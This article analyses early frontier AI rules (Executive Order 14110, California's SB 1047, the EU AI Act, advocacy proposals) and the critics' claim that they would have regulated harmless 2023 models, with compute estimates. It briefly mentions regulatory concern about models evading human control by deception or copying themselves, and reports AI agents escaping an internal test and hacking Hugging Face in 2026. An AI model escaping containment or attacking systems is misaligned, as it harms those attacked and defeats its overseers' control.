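# The argument that early frontier AI rules would have regulated systems that proved harmless

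## The early rules and the models of 2023

In 2023 and 2024, lawmakers, officials and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe proposed the first rules written specifically for the most capable artificial intelligence models. Many argued that rules were urgently needed because such a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Critics have since replied that the models of those years caused no catastrophe, so the rules would have imposed burdens without any benefit. The strength of that reply depends partly on what the rules would have required, and of whom. The proposals ranged from halting training to filing reports, and only some took effect.

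### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas an older kind of system could only sort photographs or recommend films. The frontier models of 2023 are well behind the frontier in 2026. The leading models released in 2023, or 2023-generation models, include GPT-4 from OpenAI, Claude 2 from Anthropic, Llama 2 from Meta, Falcon 180B from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Gemini 1.0 from Google.

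Llama 2 and Falcon 180B were open-weight models, which means their developers published the models' weights. Weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and modify it. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private and gave customers access to the model over the internet, so it could change the model, watch for misuse or switch it off. Meta can't do any of this to a copy of Llama 2 on somebody else's computer, and some of the fiercest disputes over the early rules were about that difference.

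Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. It measures an amount of work, like the distance a car has driven, and says nothing about how fast the computer ran. For a language model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, engineers commonly estimate it as

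C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The six comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

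A developer chooses N and D before training begins, so a model's planned training compute is known in advance. That is most of its appeal to rule-makers, because nobody knows quite what a model can do until people have trained and tested it, sometimes for months after its release. In the years up to 2023, models trained with more compute had also generally been more capable, so a large planned figure was a reasonable sign that a model would be capable. Rule-makers therefore used compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. A model that meets a rule's definition, whether by compute or by another test, is a covered model.

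Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, used compute as a substitute for capability. It covered "dual-use foundation models", which it defined partly by broad training data and a size of at least tens of billions of parameters. The main criterion, however, was that a model performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples included making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. Officials could not apply that test to a model still being planned, so Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions and keep them up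 to date. Until the Secretary did so, the order's duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or with far fewer if its training data were mainly biological sequences.

### A pause, licences and reports

The first and bluntest proposal was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter, which eventually had more than 31,000 signatories, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be verifiable and include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, while other work on AI continued. The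 letter also listed longer-term measures for governments, including specialised regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI. Much of that list reappeared in later proposals.

A licensing rule forbids a developer to train or release a covered model without official approval, much as a drug company needs a regulator's approval to sell a medicine. In 2023 the Center for AI Policy, a new advocacy group in Washington, proposed legislation under which a federal authority would monitor hardware and license the development of frontier AI. The group also wanted strict liability for severe harms, meaning a victim would not have to show that the developer was careless. It introduced itself with a named team of four and an appeal for donations, so its proposal was some distance from becoming law. The Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth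 organisation, also called for licensing that October in a joint open letter titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future*.

A reporting rule asks for less: the developer must disclose information but needs nobody's approval. Executive Order 14110 was the main American example. Companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models, or showed an intent to, had to tell the federal government about

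- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about them.

The government's standards agency was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they already had on certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. Anyone who acquired or held a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence. The reporting provisions did not let officials stop a model's release.

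The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models form a separate chapter of the AI Act, a much larger law that also covers recruitment software, medical devices, border control and other uses. Under that chapter, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers must maintain technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Like the American rules, the Act first identifies these models by a compute threshold, but its threshold is lower.

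### California's SB 1047

The fullest American attempt at a binding safety law was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually known as SB 1047. It combined a duty of care with liability. A developer would have had to take reasonable care not to produce a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". The bill used the compute threshold from Biden's order and added a minimum training cost.

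Most of the detail concerned the precautions a developer had to take before training a model and before releasing it. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down fully, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and under what conditions it would order a shutdown. The developer had to make a senior employee responsible for implementing the protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. The developer could not lawfully release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

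Other duties would have continued after release. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior officer of the company would have signed an annual statement for the state's Attorney General. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. Employees who reported dangers would have gained legal protection. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to identify their customers and find out whether those customers meant to train a covered model. The shutdown duty would have covered only copies under the developer's control, not open-weight copies that others had downloaded.

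The bill set a high bar for critical harm. Its definition covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. The same level of death or damage counted if a model caused it while acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime, such as one of intent or gross negligence, if a person did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity counted too. The bill excluded harm from information that a model supplied if an ordinary person could reasonably have found that information in public elsewhere, so a developer would not have been liable under the bill for a model that merely repeated a textbook.

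The Attorney General was responsible for enforcement and could sue for damages or ask a court to order a developer to act or to stop. Civil penalties against developers were mostly reserved for violations that caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. No official had to approve a model in advance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) stressed in its June analysis that the bill created no licensing regime. The version it analyzed came closer to one than the final text did, because from 2028 it would have required developers to obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model.

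State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote the bill, which was introduced on 7 February 2024 (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). The Senate passed a first version by 32 votes to 1. In August, after pressure from industry, legislators softened it. They replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, narrowed the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred, and dropped a planned regulatory division (Tech Policy Press tracker). They also changed the standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", so developers would have had to behave sensibly rather than vouch for a model's safety. The final bill replaced the division with a nine-member board, and a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds (Kohler, 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*). The Assembly passed this version by 48 to 16 on 28 August and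 the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day. The lobbying was so heavy that Governor Gavin Newsom said the bill "had created its own weather system" (Communications of the ACM, *California's AI Act Vetoed*). He vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting chiefly that it regulated models by their size and cost (Newsom, 2024).

### What became of the rules

No government imposed the proposed moratorium, and the laboratories kept training larger models after March 2023. Congress did not create the licensing authority that the Center for AI Policy had asked for. The governor vetoed SB 1047, though California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, a year later.

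Executive Order 14110 took effect, but President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The federal arrangement that has developed since then is voluntary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine certain new models, selected by their cyber capabilities, before other trusted partners receive them. Defense One (2026) reported that the order forbids federal agencies to impose licensing or preclearance requirements on AI products. Even so, the Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

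Of the five examples, only the European one was binding law in late 2026. Its general duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but the power to fine model providers took effect as planned on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now also evaluate models and restrict access to them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

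## The argument and who makes it

The critics' argument against the early rules has six steps, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

1. The proposed rules would have applied to the 2023-generation models.
2. Those models caused no catastrophic harm.
3. The rules would have been costly.
4. The rules would have brought no benefit to match the cost.
5. So adopting the rules would have been a net loss.
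6. So the claim that the rules were urgent was mistaken, and similar claims now deserve less belief.

Steps 1 to 4 are the premises, and any of them could be false while the others are true. Step 4, for example, does not follow from step 2, because a rule can do some good even if no catastrophe was coming. It might give officials their first reliable information about how companies test their models. A critic of the rule also has to show that such gains were small. Whether step 3 holds depends heavily on the rule. Sending test results to the Department of Commerce burdens a company much less than waiting for permission to release a product, so the argument might succeed against a licensing rule and fail against a reporting rule.

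Step 5 is a judgement about what would have happened in 2023 and 2024 under rules that mostly never took effect. Step 6 is about what people should believe when somebody warns them about the next model. Step 5 alone can't establish step 6, because a decision can turn out badly and still have been sensible when people made it. Someone could also accept step 6 without step 5. They might think that Biden's reporting rule imposed little burden and was mildly useful, but that its supporters had exaggerated the danger.

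Most critics state only one or two of the six steps, and some who appear to be making this argument are making a different one.

### The claim in hindsight

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, gives the plainest retrospective version of the argument. In *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone*, published by Techdirt in December 2024, she listed advocacy groups' proposals to prohibit or tightly restrict models above certain compute thresholds. Existing models had already passed some of those thresholds, and one proposal, by her account, would have banned Llama 2. "It was ridiculous back then; it looks more ridiculous now," she wrote.

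The first half of that verdict, that the proposals were ridiculous in 2023, has to be judged on the evidence of 2023. Only the second half depends on how the models turned out. Weiss-Blatt also drew a lesson for the future, a form of step 6, that alarm wins support for strict rules and the officials who listened come to regret it. Her main example is Gabriele Mazzini, lead author of the EU's AI Act, who admitted that the law's reach had ended up too broad. In the words she quotes, however, Mazzini was worrying about legal uncertainty for European companies and did not concede that the models were safe.

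Her evidence also has a gap. She wrote that all the proposed prohibitions rested on a claim that models past the thresholds would bring doom. Her quotations show where the groups wanted to set the thresholds, but not that any group predicted a catastrophe from the first models to cross them. The closest is a phrase from Gladstone AI, whose government-funded "Action Plan" would have treated such models as dangerous until proven safe. That is a presumption, which a harmless model does not refute in the way it would refute a forecast.

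Weiss-Blatt also quoted the venture capitalist Rohit Krishnan on where such groups set the threshold for danger: "It's always just a bit higher than where we are today." He added that people should imagine what would have happened if governments had acted on it. He seems to mean that the threshold rises each time models reach it safely, so the people who set it never have to admit a mistake. But a threshold just above today's models doesn't cover them, so his point supports step 1 better if that step refers to the models that came next. A threshold set just above the frontier in early 2023 would soon have covered newer models, and those would have been the harmless ones.

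The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made a related argument about open-weight models in January 2024, in an essay that the newsletter Ben's Bites (2024) reproduced. He rejected the claim that safety groups wanted to restrict only a handful of future models, citing published proposals that would have made it illegal to release open-weight models already in use, or would have held such models at roughly their existing level. He argued that a ban would have inconvenienced hobbyists and also undermined its supporters' own goal of safety, because researchers used Llama 2 and its many modified versions for safety work. He added that it would have helped a few companies monopolise language models. If he is right, the benefit in step 4 was partly negative.

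1a3orn also reached step 6 differently from Weiss-Blatt. He argued that since the earlier bans would have done harm, later proposals probably would too, because the arguments for them looked almost identical. This inference is about policies and does not require anyone to have made a failed prediction. Its weakness is that the same argument for restriction could be poor when applied to Llama 2 and good when applied to a much more capable model.

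Some writers dispute his picture of the safety movement. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, describes most AI safety organisations as quietly neutral about open-weight models. He writes that a few have proposed policies that happen to be incompatible with such models, but regard this as collateral damage. That is a fair reply to a charge of hostility, but a much weaker one to step 1, because a rule can ban a model without being intended to.

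James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reached something like step 6 without looking at the models. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he called the fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that had all proved wrong, such as the 1960s forecasts of mass famine, and warned that exaggerated fear could produce bad law. He also cites a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, and counters that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. The pundit's number was too high by that count, but a pandemic did soon follow, so the warning is a poor example of a false alarm.

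### The opponents of SB 1047

Because SB 1047 was still a bill in the summer of 2024, its opponents argued mostly about what it would do. Their writing supplies premises for the later argument, particularly steps 2 and 3.

Zoe Lofgren, a congresswoman from San Jose and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Senator Wiener on 7 August. In the letter, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she objected that the bill leaned towards "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as misinformation, discrimination and non-consensual deepfakes. She also thought the bill was premature, because it relied on guidance that did not exist and nobody had yet developed standard tests that could establish with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm. Neither objection amounts to saying that there was no danger. A week later,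 Lofgren and seven other members of Congress from California sent a letter to Governor Newsom.

NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), sent by a coalition of business groups, called the harms that the bill addressed "entirely theoretical" and pointed out that nobody had used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. This is the closest any of the opponents came to step 2. The point about casualties described only what had happened by August 2024, whereas "theoretical" suggests that it would not happen later either. To support that conclusion, the coalition cited academic research concluding that models like ChatGPT cannot learn independently and therefore pose no existential threat. But much of the bill concerned people who misuse a model, and a model can help them without learning independently.

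The California Chamber of Commerce led another coalition and focused on the bill's burdens. In its *Floor Alert*, sent to legislators before the final votes, the Chamber predicted high compliance costs and heavy liability that would affect start-ups, small businesses and academics who build on large models. It compared the bill to a law that made the designer of an engine guarantee that nobody would ever put the engine in a dangerous car. The comparison overstates the final bill, which required reasonable care. The Chamber anticipated this objection and asked whether releasing a model could ever count as reasonable if the developer could not rule out misuse by a stranger. It also called the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons "speculative".

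Some of the opposition came from universities. Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at several University of California campuses, with others from Stanford and the University of Southern California, signed a statement that CalChamber quoted with approval. They expected broad economic harm "in the service of questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits". Of that summer's statements, this one comes closest to making steps 3 and 4 together, although the signatories were predicting the balance of costs and benefits and could not yet know the outcome.

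Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, had a more general objection. In a written statement to the US Senate, he complained that the media amplified "hypothetical AI harms", and that large companies had an interest in spreading fear because licensing and reporting rules would burden their open-source competitors. His *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), which opposed an earlier version of SB 1047, distinguishes a technology from its applications. Ng's example of a technology is an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that it makes sense to ask about safety only once the motor is part of a product. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would stop making motors or make them too weak to be useful. Ng thought that liability for AI models would have the same effect, since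 no developer knew how to build a model that nobody could use to cause harm.

Ng's motor argument does not depend on step 2. Guided bombs kill people, but Ng would still not hold the manufacturer of their motors responsible. If someone had used GPT-4 in a catastrophic attack in 2023, Ng could have kept making his argument, but Weiss-Blatt could not have made hers.

### The normal-technology view

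Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, have set out the most developed theory behind this kind of scepticism. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that people should think of AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They think AI may well transform the economy, but over decades, because businesses and institutions change slowly. In their view, its dangers come mainly from how people use it, and the best answer to them is resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

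Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience partly because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. Restricting the model would therefore block legitimate users or fail to stop determined criminals. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff work against fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They accept that the risk is real, but would rather control dangerous materials and screen orders for synthetic DNA than control models. They call the opposite strategy nonproliferation: limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on open-weight models. They expect it to concentrate the market and to fail badly if a single barrier gives way.

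Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to build a model restricts freedom in a way that funding defences against biological attack does not. They count a high estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe as a controversial belief, because forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model to work from, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many of the scholars who opposed SB 1047 did so because they thought the state was exceeding its authority by acting on premises they did not share.

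In May 2026 the two wrote a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justified extraordinary action by governments. They gave three signs that an intervention is extraordinary:

- it restricts activity because of harm that people anticipate, not harm that has occurred
- it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that others misuse
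- it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of these signs an intervention shows, the stronger the justification it needs. They do not rule precaution out.

By that standard, the early rules differ considerably. SB 1047 was precautionary and put duties on toolmakers, but it went through the ordinary legislative process. Biden's order bypassed Congress but required only disclosure. A federal licensing law would have resembled SB 1047, with heavier restrictions.

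The essay comes closest to an argument from hindsight in its historical examples. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer, because it feared that encryption would shelter criminals. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. But Narayanan and Kapoor also mention dynamite, which terrorists did use widely, leading the public to accept more surveillance. The examples support requiring good reasons for restrictions, but they do not show that early restrictions always look foolish afterwards.

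The normal-technology view therefore supports the argument about the 2023-generation models but is a separate argument. It strengthens step 3 and explains why whoever wants to restrict a model should bear the burden of proof. It does not rest on step 2, because Narayanan and Kapoor would have objected to licensing before anyone knew how the models of 2023 would turn out. They have also warned against judging their thesis by a single release. In the companion guide they published on their site AI as Normal Technology in September 2025, they wrote that it was strange that readers had moved towards their view because GPT-5 had disappointed them.

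Their view on reporting rules conflicts with the argument. They recommend transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, because all of these reduce uncertainty however AI develops. SB 1047 contained versions of all three, and Biden's order contained the first. They also want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI's trajectory changes. They do not oppose regulation in general, and a reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

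### The veto message and two other objections

Three objections to the early rules sound much like the claim that the models proved harmless. Opponents of SB 1047 tended to use them together, but each has different consequences.

One version of the complaint is that the dangerous systems did not yet exist. This fits the Carnegie Endowment's (2024) reading of SB 1047, in which the bill would have governed the most powerful upcoming systems, just beyond GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3.2. If that is the complaint, legislators acted too early, and the obvious remedy is to wait or to write a rule that takes effect later. But this version is hard to combine with step 1 of the argument, because if the bill would have left the models of 2023 alone, their good record is no evidence of what the bill would have cost or prevented.

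Lofgren's objection that the bill addressed the wrong risks is also a separate argument. It leads naturally to a different law, about deepfakes or discrimination, rather than to no law. It also implies that existing models were already doing damage. That is consistent with step 2, which concerns only catastrophic harm, but hard to reconcile with the simpler claim that the models were harmless.

Governor Newsom relied mainly on a third objection, that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) asked whether the law should depend on the cost and computing power behind a model or on the risks of the system itself. He wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest models, since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. It would also have imposed strict standards on a large model doing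 something trivial, without considering whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. The California Chamber's coalition had made much the same point when it called the bill both too broad and too narrow.

This kind of argument can lead to more regulation as easily as less. If small models may be dangerous, a law with a high compute threshold misses them. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. His veto was a defeat for the bill's supporters, and Weiss-Blatt counted it as part of the backlash against AI panic. But Newsom did not argue that the models were harmless, and he rejected the view that no action was needed because nothing had happened yet.

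### The critics since 2024

Since 2024 the critics have written less about what the old proposals would have done and more about new ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor did in their May 2026 essay. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, a June 2026 Interconnects op-ed, Nathan Lambert and a co-author warned that new federal measures might ban open-source AI deliberately or by accident. Their worry resembles 1a3orn's, but it was about future rules. Ng has not softened his position. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, written the week the White House proposed a national legislative framework for AI, he compared exaggerated fears of AI with the fear of nuclear power, which he blames for millions of early deaths from the air pollution of other energy sources.

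In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps without supervision. A state official told legislators that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold of SB 53, the narrower law that California had passed in 2025. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, then asked the members of Congress who had signed the letter against SB 1047 whether they had changed their minds. Most declined to comment or did not answer. Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret their opposition, and Khanna repeated that regulation belonged at the federal level. That objection does not depend on whether the models are dangerous, so the attack gave him no reason to drop it.

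OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but after the attack they publicly called for a stronger SB 53. They will now accept more state regulation, though this is not an admission that SB 1047 was right. Senator Wiener drew a broader conclusion. Mission Local reported him as saying that opponents had dismissed the risks as science fiction and had been wrong. The agents ran on models three years newer than GPT-4, so the attack has no bearing on step 2. Wiener was disputing step 6, because he and his allies had issued their warnings while the models were still harmless, and critics had treated that harmlessness as a reason to discount the warnings.

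## Which models the rules would have covered

The critics' argument begins with the claim that the proposed rules would have applied to the 2023-generation models. Most of the rules set their limits in training compute, so readers can check them against rough estimates of the compute used to train each model. The claim is false for Biden's order and SB 1047, partly true for the EU's AI Act, and true for several advocacy-group proposals that no government adopted.

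### How much compute the models took

The estimate C ≈ 6 × N × D needs only a model's parameter count and the number of tokens in its training text. Meta published both for Llama 2. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, took a tenth as much compute as the largest, which was trained on the same amount of text. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which the formula puts at roughly 3.2 × 10²³ operations. The largest Llama 2 model took more than twice as much compute as GPT-3 with less than half the parameters, because Meta used nearly seven times as much text. A rule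 based on parameters can easily cover different models from one based on operations.

OpenAI published neither number for GPT-4. The usual outside estimate is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 24 times the figure for Llama 2. Estimates for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model that year, are around 5 × 10²⁵. Researchers infer these figures from hardware, training time and performance, and the estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Anthropic has not published a figure for Claude 2.

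### The limits in the laws

Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 both used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. By the usual estimates, training GPT-4 took a fifth of that, and training Llama 2 took less than a hundredth. GPT-4 would stay under the threshold even if its true figure were four times the estimate. Gemini 1.0 Ultra came closest, and would reach the threshold if its true figure were twice the estimate. No public evidence puts any general-purpose model released in 2023 above 10²⁶. The order also set a much lower threshold of 10²³, but it applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, so it didn't cover chatbots.

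The version of SB 1047 that legislators passed (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered a newly trained model only if it also cost more than $100 million to train. The developer was to reasonably assess that cost from average cloud-computing prices at the start of training. An expensive model below 10²⁶ operations was therefore outside the bill. According to the law blog Inside Global Tech, the cost condition was meant to leave out models from small companies. Many of the bill's duties also began before training, and a law passed in August 2024 could hardly have imposed those on a model that was already on the market.

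The bill set a separate threshold for companies that rent out computing clusters. It applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second and fast connections between the machines. At full capacity, which real training runs don't reach, a cluster at this threshold would complete the computation used to train the largest Llama 2 model in two hours and twenty minutes. It would need a little over two days for GPT-4 and between eleven and twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Even for these clusters, the bill required the company to check a customer's identity and intentions only if the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model.

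The EU AI Act set its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. General-purpose models trained with more compute than that are presumed to pose systemic risk and are subject to the Act's heavier duties. GPT-4's training compute was about twice the threshold, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra's was about five times. Falcon 180B and Llama 2 are under it.

The Act's lighter duties still apply to general-purpose models below the threshold, with exemptions for open-source developers. Models above the threshold lose those exemptions, according to IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. It also says that the European and American thresholds are aimed at future models with unknown capabilities, and that few existing models met them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the European regime still covers more models than any American state law. So step 1 holds for the AI Act, although the duties on model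 providers began in August 2025, more than two years after OpenAI released GPT-4.

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter applied to systems "more powerful than GPT-4" and set no numerical threshold. That wording excluded GPT-4 itself and anything weaker, including Llama 2, Claude 2 and Falcon 180B. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google presented as at least equal to GPT-4, is the only model in this group that the pause might have delayed.

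### The limits that advocacy groups proposed

The critics' case is much better when they turn from laws to proposals. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, invited public comments on AI policy. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, suggested rules for "powerful AI systems". As 1a3orn reports the document, a system could qualify in any of three ways:

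- by training compute, for example 10²³ FLOP
- by size, for example 80 billion parameters
- by a benchmark score, for example above 70 percent on the MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

GPT-3 had passed the first two of these thresholds three years earlier. The largest Llama 2 model used eight times the threshold for compute, although the smallest stayed just below it. The comment said that the compute threshold would change over time to account for better algorithms, and 1a3orn takes this to mean it would fall.

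The Center for AI Safety gave its own readers a different impression. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #12*, in an article on the same consultation, said that current proposals would require licences only for a "small handful" of frontier systems such as GPT-4 and Google's PaLM, and that start-ups and open-source developers would probably notice nothing. But PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 25 times the figure in the comment, and plenty of models lay between the two. This may be carelessness rather than concealment, since the newsletter was summarising several organisations' submissions and the comment offered its numbers as examples, but critics who took those numbers literally were reading them correctly.

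The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that wanted a federal licensing authority, also began with a list of tests, and a model counted as frontier AI if it met any one of them. Two of the tests were a score of 70 percent on the MMLU and training on more than a trillion tokens. Another was a parameter threshold, which people discussing the proposal on the forum LessWrong put at 70 or 80 billion, and there was apparently one for training cost. The token test would have covered the most models. Llama 2 was trained on two trillion tokens, and one participant in the discussion named six other families of open language models from the previous six months that were trained on at least a trillion.

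The group later raised its limits. According to 1a3orn, its representatives said in an interview that a model would be "high risk" if it was trained with at least 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP or scored above 85 percent on the MMLU, and that its developer could not publish the weights. These limits would no longer have covered Llama 2. They would have covered Falcon 180B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though its developer was in Abu Dhabi and might have ignored an American rule.

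The table compares these limits with the models. "Yes" means only that the model meets the definition.

| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047: 10²⁶ (SB 1047 also $100 million) | EU AI Act, systemic risk: 10²⁵ | Center for AI Safety comment: 10²³, 80 billion parameters or 70% MMLU | Center for AI Policy, first criteria: 1 trillion tokens, 70 or 80 billion parameters, or 70% MMLU | Center for AI Policy, later criteria: 3 × 10²⁴ or 85% MMLU |
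|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.2 × 10²³ | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Falcon 180B | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | about 5 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

1a3orn's list has several more entries. The Future Society, a think tank that advised European officials, proposed a category for models with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP or an MMLU score between 68 and 88 percent. Llama 2 met both criteria, with a score of 68.9 percent. Providers in that category would have had to be able to withdraw a model after release, which is impossible once other people have downloaded the weights. The campaign group PauseAI suggested requiring official approval for training runs above a certain size, such as 1 billion parameters. The smallest Llama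 2 model has 7 billion. A group called StopAI wanted to end all AI trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a non-profit that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities, called on the government to stop Meta from releasing Llama 2.

These entries are not equally serious as policy. The Center for AI Policy was drafting legislation, the Center for AI Safety was answering a consultation, and Ladish was stating an opinion. 1a3orn's list is still enough to refute the claim he was arguing against, that nobody had tried to restrict existing open-weight models. But it does not show that lawmakers were about to act on any of these figures. The lowest threshold lawmakers enacted for extra safety duties, the EU's 10²⁵, is a hundred times the Center for AI Safety's figure.

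### Being covered and being restricted

The definition of a covered model determines which models a rule applies to, and the rest of the rule determines what their developers must or may not do. Biden's order required developers of covered models to file paperwork, while a licensing rule could allow an official to forbid a model's release. Critics who say that a proposal "would have banned Llama 2" sometimes infer the ban from the definition without checking what the proposal required of covered models.

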